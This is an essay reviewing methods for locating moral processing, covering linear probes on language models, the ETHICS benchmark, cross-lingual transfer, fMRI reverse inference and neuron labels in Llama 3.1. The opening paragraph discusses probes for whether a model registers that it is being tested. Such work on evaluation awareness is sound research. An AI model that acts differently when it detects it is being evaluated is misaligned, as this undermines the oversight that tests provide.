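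Even wording within a format can decide the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) also studied probes for whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Each probe is a direction, computed by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for another. Noël wrapped identical task texts in different framings. Two directions built with the same framings from separate halves of the texts were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the framings differed. In the 400 prompts used to score the directions, a word-count classifier could separate the tests from the real requests almost perfectly. Directions that Noël built with scrambled labels still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. Researchers often compute moral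 directions by the same subtraction, so a "care direction" may partly reflect how someone chose to write about care.

### Lying to protect and lying to humiliate

Reblitz-Richardson tried to remove the vocabulary cue from the texts. On his standard pairs, which contrast words like "betrayed" and "greeted", a classifier using only word counts scored 86 percent. He then wrote 200 harder pairs in which both sentences describe the same basic act, and only a word or two determines whether it is right or wrong. Because the labels are "moral" and "immoral", the probe has to learn something closer to a moral judgment than it did on the standard pairs.

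| Construction (50 pairs each) | Example | Word-count accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Lying to parents to *protect* or to *humiliate* a brother | 64% |
| Target | Giving the last loaf to a *hungry* or a *wealthy* stranger | 59% |
| Consequence | Keeping a secret to keep a sister *safe* or *hurt* | 61% |
| Role reversal | A judge accepting a gift to free an *innocent* or a *guilty* prisoner | 57% |

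Every sentence has 8 to 20 words, and no sentence contains any of 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder" or "torture". The two sentences in a pair share at least 60 percent of their content words. Both were always in the same part of the data, so a classifier could not learn from one sentence and apply what it learned to the other. Across all pairs, the word-count classifier reached 63 percent.

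The main test trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, taking each construction in turn as the one left out. On the finished OLMo-2 1B, the probe averaged 84.8 percent, with scores from 80 to 91 percent. That is barely below the 85.8 percent it reached when the training and test pairs came from the same constructions. Word counts managed only 59.8 percent on the same transfer. A probe that had merely learned that "humiliate" marks the immoral sentence would have had little to go on when the test sentences turned on "guilty". The result therefore rules out a memorised list of contrast words as the main explanation. (The separation between constructions isn't complete, though. "Protect" marks the moral side in sample pairs from both the motive and the role-reversal sets.)

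Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads "moral valence from context". The comparison with word counts doesn't quite establish that, because a word-count classifier treats all words as equally unrelated and so can't apply what it learns about "safe" to "welcome". A language model's embeddings probably place "safe", "welcome", "protect" and "innocent" nearer to one another than to "hurt", "unwelcome", "humiliate" and "guilty". A probe could therefore learn from three constructions that the more pleasant word marks the moral sentence, and apply this to the fourth, even if the network never combines the word with the act.

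The bread pair is evidence against the pleasantness explanation. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy", yet it appears in the moral sentence, so a probe for pleasantness should get that pair backwards. If most of the target pairs are like this one, pleasantness can't easily explain a transfer score of at least 80 percent. That inference also depends on how Reblitz-Richardson scored the transfer. For the word-count classifier, he used the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever was higher. If he scored the transfer the same way, a probe that was consistently backwards would also score high.

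A stronger baseline would help to settle this. The simplest is the same probe trained on the average of the model's word embeddings, before any layer has run. *Structured but Silent* (2026) instead used sentence embeddings from a separate model. It probed Llama 3.1 8B for the kind of capability a user's request calls for, on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes reached 79 percent, while the sentence embeddings and a classifier based on short word sequences both reached about 62 percent.

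Pairs with exactly the same words would be an even better test. "She lied to the murderer to protect the child" and "She lied to the child to protect the murderer" have identical word counts and identical average embeddings, so either baseline would score exactly 50 percent. A probe that did better on many such pairs would have to rely on what the network does with word order. Reblitz-Richardson calls role reversal his decisive case because the same components appear on both sides, but his sample pairs still swap one word for another.

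His results over the course of training show how much vocabulary matters. He ran four probes on the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and noted when each probe's accuracy, averaged over the layers, first reached 70 percent.

| Probe | Word-count accuracy | Training step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Harder moral pairs | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
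| Grammatical word order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probe succeeds earlier in training when words alone better predict the answer. Reblitz-Richardson describes the emergence as staged, but he grants that the order of onset can't separate combination from lexical difficulty. The order therefore doesn't establish that the model learns moral words first and moral combinations later, and he rests his case on the transfer test. Transfer was near chance (55 percent) before training, reached 78 percent by step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82 percent by step 9,000. The model clearly learned something in that time, though better word embeddings could account for part of it.

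All of these results come from one small model and English sentences. Reblitz-Richardson also describes three standard checks he did not run on the original pairs: holding out whole words, separating surface features such as sentence length from the moral label, and testing on paraphrases. He argues that transfer between constructions covers the first two, and he leaves paraphrase for later work.

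### Five ethical frameworks, five questions

Paraphrase mattered a great deal in a larger study. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent ethical frameworks separately or reduce them to a single scale from bad to good. They used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios in five parts: deontology (rules and duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They ran the scenarios through six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained a linear probe for each framework at every layer, on the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

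The probes did well within a single framework, reaching 95 percent accuracy for virtue and 84 percent for utilitarianism in Llama-3.3-70B. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four frameworks, using a layer 65 percent of the way through the network. A deontology probe got 67 percent on virtue, while a commonsense probe got 51 percent on justice, which is about chance. The failing probes often still made high-confidence predictions. The researchers reasoned that if the model had only one scale of good and bad, every probe should transfer about equally well, so they took the uneven results as evidence of separate but overlapping representations.

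However, the prompts for each framework also asked different questions. Utilitarian prompts presented two scenarios and asked which was preferable. Deontological prompts asked whether a scenario should occur, commonsense prompts whether it was morally acceptable, and justice prompts whether it was just. Virtue prompts asked whether a behavior reflected a given trait. This is not a moral verdict, since "yes" could be the right answer for a cruel act paired with the trait "cruel". A probe trained with one question may fail on another because the task has changed. Xu and colleagues reply that surface cues would have transferred uniformly, but this holds only for cues that all five datasets share. Cues specific to one or two datasets would produce the kind of uneven transfer they found.

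They chose the 65 percent depth because transfer between frameworks seemed to peak there in every model, and they suggest that this is an intrinsic property of transformers. But their plots compare only four depths per model, which for Gemma-3-4B were 1, 25, 65 and 94 percent. Transfer in that model was highest at 65 percent, but the true maximum could lie anywhere between 25 and 94 percent. Agreement among models is also less surprising when so few depths were compared.

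Xu and colleagues also looked for a connection with behavior. For each scenario, they combined the predictions of the deontology and utilitarianism probes into a conflict score:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the two probes assign to the positive label, and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a conflict of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If p_u is 0.45 instead, the utilitarian probe is nearly undecided and the conflict drops to 0.05. Xu and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each scenario in a set of high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios and measured how much the answers varied. Conflict correlated with variability at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B, so it accounted for roughly 8 to 13 percent of the variation. The researchers acknowledge that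 difficulty could explain the correlation, because a hard or ambiguous scenario might both split the probes and make the model's answers less consistent.

They chose not to run control tasks, relying instead on uneven transfer, the link with behavior and replication across models to show that the probes were detecting ethical content. After submitting the paper, they ran further checks, which they report without figures. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. They conclude that the probes depend partly on wording specific to the benchmark, and that this qualifies all their claims about ethical representations. They are right that the paraphrase check was more informative than a control task with random labels, which would probably have missed the problem.

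They also steered the models along the probes' directions, which changed whether the models preferred answer A or B but did not make their ethical answers more accurate. This may be because the probes had partly learned to detect the letter the model was about to give. The probes used the last token before the answer, where information about that letter is likely to be present, and for the utilitarian prompts the label was just the position of the more pleasant scenario. But a shared letter direction can't be the full explanation, because it should have helped the probes transfer better than they did.

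The lack of improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a direction does encode acceptability and half of the scenarios are acceptable. Adding the direction to every hidden state would push every answer toward "acceptable", correcting some mistakes on the acceptable half and creating new ones on the other half, so overall accuracy might not rise. A better test would have the letter A stand for "acceptable" in half of the prompts and "unacceptable" in the rest, then check whether steering shifts answers toward one verdict or toward one letter.

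Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as a robust finding. It is robust as a description of how these probes behave on these prompts, but whether it also describes how the models organise ethics is uncertain until someone asks the same question about all five sets of scenarios.

### From English to Chinese

Translating a text changes its words more than paraphrasing it does. English and Chinese words share almost no tokens, so a probe that has learned only English word forms should fail on Chinese text. Hu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1 in *The Straight and Narrow* (2026). They had Gemini 3 Pro write 4,208 short texts in English and 11,014 in Chinese around keywords from two moral dictionaries. Each text belongs to one of ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. A probe trained and tested on English classified 65.6 percent of texts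 correctly at layer 17, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy within Chinese peaked at about 63 percent, at similar layers.

A probe could easily pass this test from vocabulary, because the sentences contain words that practically name their category. In one example, a person at an animal shelter says "I expressed my compassion by volunteering to help them", and in the contrasting version the person expresses "apathy".

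For the transfer test, Hu and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each category in each language and tested it on the other language. They report the results mostly as the accuracy from English to Chinese minus the accuracy from Chinese to English. This difference was about −0.28 for care and +0.30 for the virtue side of sanctity. A small difference can mean that transfer works well both ways or poorly both ways, and three categories with small differences transferred poorly. A difference of 30 points also means that accuracy in the weaker direction can't exceed 70 percent. Only the vice side of sanctity, which covers filth and degradation, transferred well in both directions with little difference between them.

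Hu and colleagues explain the gaps culturally. They suggest, for example, that Chinese probes for care generalise better because the Confucian idea of *ren* covers more than the English idea of avoiding harm. One simpler possible explanation is that the two dictionaries are not translations of each other. The Chinese one lists an idiom for incorruptibility under loyalty, where an English reader would expect fairness, and lists public demonstrations as a vice against authority. Another is that a probe has the right direction but the wrong threshold. If Chinese hidden states are shifted slightly relative to English ones, an English probe may label nearly every Chinese sentence positive, which lowers its accuracy even though it still ranks the sentences correctly.

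*MET* (2026) trained a small model on moral reasoning in one language at a time and found that the benefits to other languages followed linguistic similarity more than cultural similarity, which is another reason for caution. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which share a word order, improved results in the other by 2.1 points. Training on Chinese improved results in Korean by 0.8 points, and training on Korean made results in Chinese slightly worse.

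Successful transfer between languages would not settle whether the probe reads moral content. A multilingual model may represent "compassion" and its Chinese equivalent similarly, so a probe that detects only this concept would work in both languages. Changing the language therefore tests whether the probe depends on word forms, but not whether it depends on word meanings. Translating pairs like "lied to protect" and "lied to humiliate" would be more useful because it would test for both kinds of dependence at once. Shared moral information also doesn't guarantee the same verdicts across languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models in six languages and found that their moral judgments changed substantially with the language, while the structure of their reasoning stayed similar.

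### What a probing claim about morality needs

Each shortcut calls for its own control, and passing one says little about the others.

| The probe may rely on | Control | Result that would count against the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised word labels | A random label for each word, kept across sentences | Much lower accuracy than with the real labels |
| Particular words | Test words that never appear in training | Little loss of accuracy |
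| The general meaning of single words | The same probe on averaged word embeddings; pairs with the same words in a different order | Accuracy clearly above the embeddings, or above 50 percent on the reordered pairs |
| Topic | Moral and neutral texts about the same people, places and events | Little loss of accuracy |
| Template or answer letter | Every question with every type of scenario, and letters that swap meaning | Predictions that follow the scenario |
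| Style of the dataset | Paraphrases by different writers, and translations | The same prediction for the same content |

The embedding baseline takes the least work of these checks, because the researcher already has the embeddings as the input to the first layer. It also addresses the main doubt about the harder moral pairs. Paraphrases take more work but are hard to replace, as Xu and colleagues found. For translations, researchers should report the accuracy in each direction and a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

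Comparisons between models also need several versions of the texts. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably by this kind of score takes about nine or ten different framings, but studies usually use one. Adding more examples in the same framing hardly helps, because they all share its peculiarities.

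## When does activity in a place show that a particular process is at work?

A probing study starts with texts already sorted into moral and neutral, but many other claims about where morality is located start with activity. A researcher gives people or a model a task and finds that a certain place is active. Because earlier studies linked that place to emotion or ethics, the researcher concludes that the new task also involved emotion or ethical thinking. Neuroscientists call this step *reverse inference*, and they were debating it long before anyone looked for moral neurons in a language model.

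*Forward inference* goes from a mental process to brain activity. For instance, experimenters frighten people in a scanner and record which regions respond. The results give an estimate of how often a region is active when people are afraid. They don't show how often people are afraid when the region is active, which may be very different, just as rain nearly always comes with clouds but many cloudy days are dry. Henson (2006) uses the term differently, to mean using different patterns of brain activity to decide between theories.

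Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small volumes that each contain many neurons. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in fMRI papers. One of his examples is a study that found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

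Activity in the striatum would show that an animal feels rewarded if the striatum were active only then. If other processes activate it too, inferring reward from the activity is like inferring that it rained because the grass is wet. Poldrack wanted to know how much evidence a given activation provides. He did not want to ban such reasoning, since wet grass is some evidence of rain.

### The arithmetic

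Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) · P(process) / [P(active | process) · P(process) + P(active | no process) · P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior probability that the task engages the process, before anyone looks at the scan. P(active | process) is the probability of activity when the process is present, which forward inference estimates. P(active | no process) is the probability of activity when the process is absent, which researchers often leave out.

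Suppose the prior probability of the process is 0.5 and the region is active in 80 percent of cases where the process is present. If the region is also active in 30 percent of other cases, the probability of the process given activity is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73 percent. If it is active in 60 percent of other cases, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57 percent. Activity is then only weak evidence of the process, although the forward inference from process to activity is as good as before.

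The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds after the scan equal the odds before it multiplied by

P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

This ratio is the *Bayes factor*, also called the likelihood ratio. It is 2.7 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, whatever the prior.

| Prior | Active in 30% of other cases | Active in 60% of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13% |
| 50% | 73% | 57% |
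| 90% | 96% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the researcher was nearly sure before the scan that the process was at work, so the activity adds little confidence. In the top row, the process remains unlikely even after a region associated with it becomes active.

Poldrack estimated the ratio for language and Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, one of the best-known pairings of a function with a brain region. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity within a 20-millimetre cube. The cube was active in 166 of 869 comparisons about language (19 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 percent). The Bayes factor is 2.3, which raises a prior of 50 percent to 69 percent and is weak evidence by a common convention that treats anything below 3 as weak.

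Even the 69 percent depends on a generous prior of 50 percent. Only 27 percent of the comparisons in the database concerned language, and using that as the prior lowers the result to 45 percent. A comparison that activated the cube was therefore more likely to be about something other than language.

The size of the region also matters. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube at the same point and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. Poldrack notes that Broca's area, as researchers commonly define it, has roughly the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many everyday inferences from it are probably weak.

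### Pushing a man off a footbridge

The best-known reverse inference about morality comes from an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001), which Díaz (2019) uses as a test case in *Using fMRI in experimental philosophy*. People in a scanner responded to three kinds of dilemma. In an impersonal moral dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In a personal moral dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The non-moral dilemmas were choices such as which of two coupons to use in a shop.

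Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person to save five. Greene and colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing someone provokes an emotional reaction. The scans seemed to support this. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus (areas 9–10, 31 and 39 on the standard numbered map of the cortex). Earlier studies had associated all three with emotion. Personal dilemmas also produced less activity in areas associated with working memory.

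Greene later used this work to argue that the intuition against pushing deserves less trust, because people should not rely on automatic reactions in unfamiliar situations and trolley dilemmas are unfamiliar. This argument works only if activity in the brain regions involved indicates emotion specifically. If the activity indicates careful thought about what the man on the bridge wants, the scans give no reason to distrust that intuition.

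Díaz checked the regions in Neurosynth, a database of activated locations and frequent words extracted automatically from thousands of fMRI papers. Among the areas he could look up, only the medial prefrontal one was consistently associated with emotion. Neurosynth also estimates how likely a paper is to use a given term if it reports activity at a given location.

| Term | Probability given activity | Implied Bayes factor |
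|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| Theory of mind | 0.83 | 4.9 |
| Moral | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Economic | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| Autobiographical | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Emotional | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Affective | 0.68 | 2.1 |

(The probabilities add up to more than one because a paper can use several of the terms. The last column follows from them because Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 50 percent.)

Mentalizing means working out what other people think, want or intend. On these figures, activity in the region is better evidence of mentalizing than of emotion. A dilemma about using physical force on a particular man may well require more mentalizing than a dilemma about a switch, so mentalizing is a serious rival explanation for the activity.

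The high figure for "moral" means that papers reporting activity there often mention morality, perhaps because many of them gave people moral tasks. That doesn't justify the inference. Greene and colleagues already knew their task was moral and wanted to know which mental process produced the answers, which they couldn't identify from a label for the task. Poldrack raised a related problem with BrainMap, whose categories, such as "memory", "attention" and "reasoning", are much coarser than the processes psychologists distinguish.

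Greene and colleagues also had evidence from response times. People who called pushing appropriate took longer to answer than people who called it inappropriate, and the pattern was reversed for impersonal dilemmas. Greene and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the first group had to overcome an emotional reaction. Poldrack accepts that such behavior can strengthen a reverse inference by raising the prior, to the extent that the interpretation is plausible. But people might also answer slowly for other reasons, such as weighing a rule against the number of lives.

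### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Neurosynth became the subject of a dispute in 2015, when the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to study the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Other researchers had linked this region, on the inner surface of the brain, to pain, conflict, executive control and the detection of important events. Lieberman and Eisenberger concluded that it "is selective for pain". They had a stake in the answer, because in 2003 they had inferred from activity there that social rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain.

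In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani describe Lieberman and Eisenberger's argument as a comparison of Neurosynth's scores for four groups of terms at eight points in the region. Pain had the highest scores at all eight. It also scored higher than the more than 3,000 other terms in the database. The scores were z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association is not zero.

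Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that a z-score can't support this conclusion because it doesn't measure how strong an association is. If a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time over a million tosses, the z-score is 20 and the coin is almost certainly biased, but someone who bets on heads will still lose nearly half the time. Similarly, a region can have a very high z-score for pain even if only a small minority of the studies that report activity there involve pain.

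Yarkoni then showed in *Still not selective* how much the result depends on the prior. With Neurosynth's default prior of 50 percent, the probability of "pain" given activity in the region can reach about 85 percent. But only 3.5 percent of the papers in the database use the word. A Bayes factor that raises 50 percent to 85 percent raises 3.5 percent to only about 17 percent, and Yarkoni reports that the figure was no higher than 10 percent at most points in the region. "Motor", which occurs in about 18 percent of papers, had a considerably higher probability than "pain" throughout the region, so someone guessing a study's topic from this activity alone would do better to guess movement.

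This doesn't show that the region is for movement. "Motor" scores well largely because many papers use the word, and it would score lower if more laboratories studied pain. Yarkoni himself says that neither 50 nor 3.5 percent is a realistic prior, because the frequency of a word in abstracts is a poor guide to how often a process occurs in people's heads. The prior for pain should be high in a study that burns people's hands and very low in one that shows them photographs of houses, so no single setting of the database can be right for both.

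Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that "selective" has a strong sense, in which only pain activates the region, and a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other candidates do. They said they had meant the weak sense, which Yarkoni thought stretched the word beyond common use. The weak sense is close to "specific" as applied to parts of a network, and it depends on the choice of controls in the same way. Pain can activate the region more reliably than three other processes but less reliably than a fourth. Evidence of weak selectivity also doesn't justify concluding from activity in the region that a person is in pain, and the 2003 study needed that kind of inference.

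### When reverse inference works

Even critics accept that reverse inference has a role in discovery. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak form, which only proposes a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which gives a reason to accept one. Unexpected activity in a pain region is a good reason to ask participants whether something hurt. *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004), which Poldrack co-wrote two years before his critique, was more hopeful about the method. It proposed that activity in well-understood structures can serve as a marker of particular processes, and gave the example of separate areas of the prefrontal cortex for the sounds and the meanings of words.

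Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) defend the strong form well in *There and Up Again*. They argue that a scan doesn't have to pick one process out of everything a brain can do, because researchers often have two rival hypotheses and need only a reason to prefer one. In the trolley case, both hypotheses assume that people normally choose to save more lives and that something stops them on the footbridge. They differ over whether it is an abstract rule against using a person as a means or a negative emotion. The rule hypothesis predicts activity in regions for rule-based reasoning and allows emotion as a side effect. The emotion hypothesis requires extra activity in emotional regions when people consider pushing. Greene and colleagues found such activity and saw no increase in the regions for reasoning, so Del Pinal and Nathan conclude that the scans favour the emotion hypothesis.

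This makes the problem much more manageable. It no longer matters that the medial prefrontal cortex also responds to autobiographical memory, if neither hypothesis mentions memory. What matters is the ratio

P(activity | emotion stops people) / P(activity | a rule stops people)

and this can be large even for a region that many processes activate.

In the trolley case, though, it is hard to show that the ratio is large. Díaz points out that, under the rule hypothesis, people apply a rule in both kinds of dilemma, one about saving lives at the switch and one about using people on the footbridge. An fMRI comparison subtracts activity in one condition from activity in the other, so a process engaged equally in both disappears from the result. The rule hypothesis therefore predicts no increase in reasoning regions, and the scans showed none. They did show less activity in two areas that might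 support the use of rules, which would count against the hypothesis if those areas do support it. But Díaz found no consistent association in Neurosynth between either area and the word "rule". The database held 790 studies associated with "emotion" and only 141 with "rule", so the result for "rule" rests on much less evidence. Emotional activity is likely on either hypothesis, because emotion may accompany a rule without deciding the answer.

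Besides the scans, Del Pinal and Nathan cite studies of patients with brain damage and an experiment in which people became more willing to push the man after something had put them in a good mood. These results are more direct evidence of whether emotion affects the verdict, because something changed the emotion and the answers changed with it.

Other defenders restrict the calculation to a single task. Calzavarini and Cevolani report that Edouard Machery would drop the prior and compare only how well each hypothesis predicts the activity, while Florian Hutzler would estimate every probability within the specific task. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of all studies without emotion, mainly because it responds to faces and memory tasks. In an experiment with no faces and little to remember, it might be active only 20 percent of the time without emotion. If emotion still activates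 it 80 percent of the time, the Bayes factor rises from 1.3 to 4. Pooled figures from a database can therefore make a reverse inference look weaker than it is. But the 20 percent figure is hard to estimate, because doing so requires runs of the same task in which the researcher knows that emotion is absent.

Another proposal is to train a classifier to associate a process with a pattern of activity across many regions instead of activity in one. A pattern can be more selective than any of its parts. Díaz doubts that this helps much with moral dilemmas, because they engage many processes at once and the classifier might be matching any of them. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, adds that classifiers support *predictive* reverse inference, in which activity is a reliable sign of a process, but not *functional* reverse inference, in which activity is a sign of a process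 because the region's function is to carry it out. A blood test for haemoglobin A1C, for example, can detect diabetes well without measuring its cause. Similarly, if region A carries out a process and always activates region B, then B predicts the process as well as A does. A claim about where moral judgment happens needs functional reverse inference.

### Neurons with labels

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 54 moral prompts and recorded which neurons were unusually active, a method that invites the same inference. They used Monitor, a dashboard from the interpretability group Transluce that has a written description for nearly every neuron. To produce each description, the system collects the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, has a language model propose explanations,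 and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity.

For each prompt, Monitor lists neurons whose activations came close to their most extreme values, roughly the top or bottom one in 100,000. It scores each neuron by dividing its activation by that neuron's extreme value. After dropping negative scores, Dasdan and colleagues had between 21,000 and 50,000 neurons for most prompts. They labeled a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a list, then removed 88 false matches. The list includes "moral", "duty" and "guilt", but also "safety", "values", "bias" and "consequence".

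| Prompts | Number | Ethical neurons among the top ten | Median position of the first ethical neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics | 17 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Role-play in a profession | 6 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Trolley problem, varying how the trolley is diverted | 15 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Trolley problem, varying who the people are | 16 | 2.0 | 3 |

In all four groups, about 5 percent of the listed neurons had an ethical label. If the list were in random order, the first ethical neuron would typically appear around position 13. Ethical neurons therefore rank somewhat higher than chance in the first two groups and clearly higher in the trolley prompts.

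Higher activity in neurons described as responding to ethics does not show that the trolley problem engages the model's moral reasoning more than a question about abortion law does. That conclusion is a reverse inference in two steps. The first step infers content from activity. If a neuron whose strongest examples were about ethics is very active now, the present text is probably about ethics too. The descriptions give this step some support, because the system wrote them by looking at what the texts that produced high activity had in common. The second step infers process from content, concluding that the model is engaged in moral reasoning because the text is about ethics. Nothing in the descriptions supports this step, since a neuron could respond to moral subject matter while the model counts words.

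Other entries in the same results show how unreliable it can be to infer a process from activity. Monitor also groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters. For 8 of the 17 prompts in the first group, a cluster about sport was among the ten largest, even where the prompt had nothing to do with sport. It was the sixth largest for the question about abortion. The trolley prompt, which mentions five people "tied up" on the tracks, produced a cluster about restraint and bondage. The sport cluster is presumably not evidence that the model thinks about abortion as a sport. A label about ethics deserves the same caution, although readers are less likely to question it because it fits the task so well.

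The trolley result depends heavily on one neuron in layer 16, and Dasdan and colleagues say that the summary figures are sensitive to its label. The neuron's description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, which is close to a description of the trolley problem itself. That problem is famous enough to appear many times in the training data, so the neuron might take part in moral judgment or might only respond to a familiar puzzle. Explicit moral vocabulary was not enough to bring an ethical neuron to the top, since the first one appeared at position 78 when the prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations.

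The measurements are also noisy. Two of the 54 prompts differed only in spacing, yet their first ethical neurons ranked fourth and second, and the prompts shared only six of their top ten neurons. Monitor computes activity over the model's answer as well as the prompt, and the exported data do not show which token activated a neuron. An ethical neuron may therefore rank high because the model had just written the word "utilitarian". In that case the neuron would be active during the explanation, which could be too late to influence a verdict the model had already given.

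Dasdan and colleagues warn that neither the share of ethical neurons nor their rank shows how much they contribute to the model's conclusions. A highly ranked ethical neuron may have no effect on the answer, and a neuron described as medical may carry the fact that decides it, such as how much a patient is suffering. They did not ablate or patch anything, and they had no comparable non-moral prompts.

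They reached this position over two versions of the paper. In the June 2026 version, they already acknowledged that their evidence was correlational, but much of their language went further. They described the 5 percent as the model's constant ethical "capacity" and said that the same ethics neurons "fire harder and earlier" when a prompt uses an ethical frame. They called the neuron in layer 16 an "Invariant Ethics Neuron" because it kept its rank when the model picked words at two different levels of randomness. They described the moral conclusion as "downstream" of a frame that the prompt's vocabulary selects.

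The October revision keeps most of the numbers but withdraws much of the interpretation. It explains that the scores measure activation relative to each neuron's own extremes, not raw activation as the June version had said, so a higher score need not mean that one neuron is more active than another. A neuron's position in the sorted list also does not show when anything happens. The revision drops the claim about stability and treats the account of frames as one hypothesis among several, alongside ordinary overlap in vocabulary and sensible attention to the details of a case. For the trolley prompts, the June version emphasised that eight of the top ten neurons did not have ethical labels, while the revision emphasises that ethical labels were about four times as common in the top ten as in the whole list. Both statements describe the same 20 percent, and without a baseline the data do not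 support one reading over the other.

### Measuring the base rate

The missing baseline is hard to obtain for a brain because researchers depend on which experiments laboratories have run and published, and on how the papers describe them. Anyone with the weights of an open neural network can measure its baseline by running it on a million texts of any kind and counting how often a neuron is active on each. The runs need no volunteers, and the same text gives essentially the same activations every time.

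A researcher could test the neuron in layer 16 with four sets of texts. The first would be trolley dilemmas. The second would match each dilemma with a railway text of the same length in which a dispatcher diverts five empty wagons and nobody is in danger. The third would describe people being rescued from a train, with no decision for anyone to make, and the fourth would pose dilemmas about saving lives in a hospital. If the neuron ranks in the top ten for 80 percent of the trolley dilemmas and 5 percent of the wagon texts, the Bayes factor for a dilemma over a plain railway text is 16. If it also does so for 60 percent of the rescue stories, the factor for a dilemma over a rescue is only 1.3, and "people in danger" would be a better label than "ethics". The hospital dilemmas would show whether the neuron also ranks highly for dilemmas without a trolley. To check the overall share, it would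 be enough to run the same word list on recipes, match reports and railway timetables. If 5 percent of the listed neurons count as ethical there too, the figure is not evidence of moral processing.

The chance that a text flagged by a probe is moral also depends on the base rate. Reblitz-Richardson's probes classified about 95 percent of texts correctly in sets that were half moral and half neutral. Suppose a monitor has that accuracy on both kinds of text, but only 3 percent of the texts it checks are moral. Of every 1,000 texts, it would correctly flag about 28 and wrongly flag about 48, so only about 37 percent of the flagged texts would be moral. Yarkoni asked what the right prior is, and here the operator can estimate it from a sample of the texts.

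Even with a million texts, researchers can calculate base rates only for properties that someone can label, and it is far easier to label what a text is about than what a model is doing with it. They can reduce this problem by keeping the text fixed and varying the task, asking the model either whether the act in "She betrayed the woman" was wrong or how many words the sentence contains. A neuron that is equally active for both questions is responding to the subject matter. One that is active only for the first is more likely to be involved in judging, though it could also be responding to the word "wrong" in the question. Asking whether "wrong" is an adjective would help distinguish these possibilities. If the neuron stays inactive for that question, its activity for the first is good evidence that the model has been asked for a moral judgment, but the model might give the same answer without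 that activity.

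## Did neuroscience find a moral area in the brain?

When neuroscientists began scanning people during moral judgment, around 2000, many expected to find a brain region dedicated to it. They subtracted the activity for non-moral material from that for moral material and looked at which regions were left. Young and Dungan (2012) reviewed the first decade of this work in *Where in the brain is morality?* and concluded that researchers had found no dedicated region.

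### Stealing a car, licking a toilet

The early experiments used comparisons like these:

| Moral material | Control | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| "We break the law when necessary" | "Stones are made of water" | People and their motives |
| "A steals a car" | "A waits a walk" | The question: right or wrong, or good or bad grammar |
| "He shot the victim to death" | "He licked the dirty toilet" | A victim and a death |
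| Pictures of assaults and war | Pictures of wounds and dangerous animals | Someone who means to do harm |

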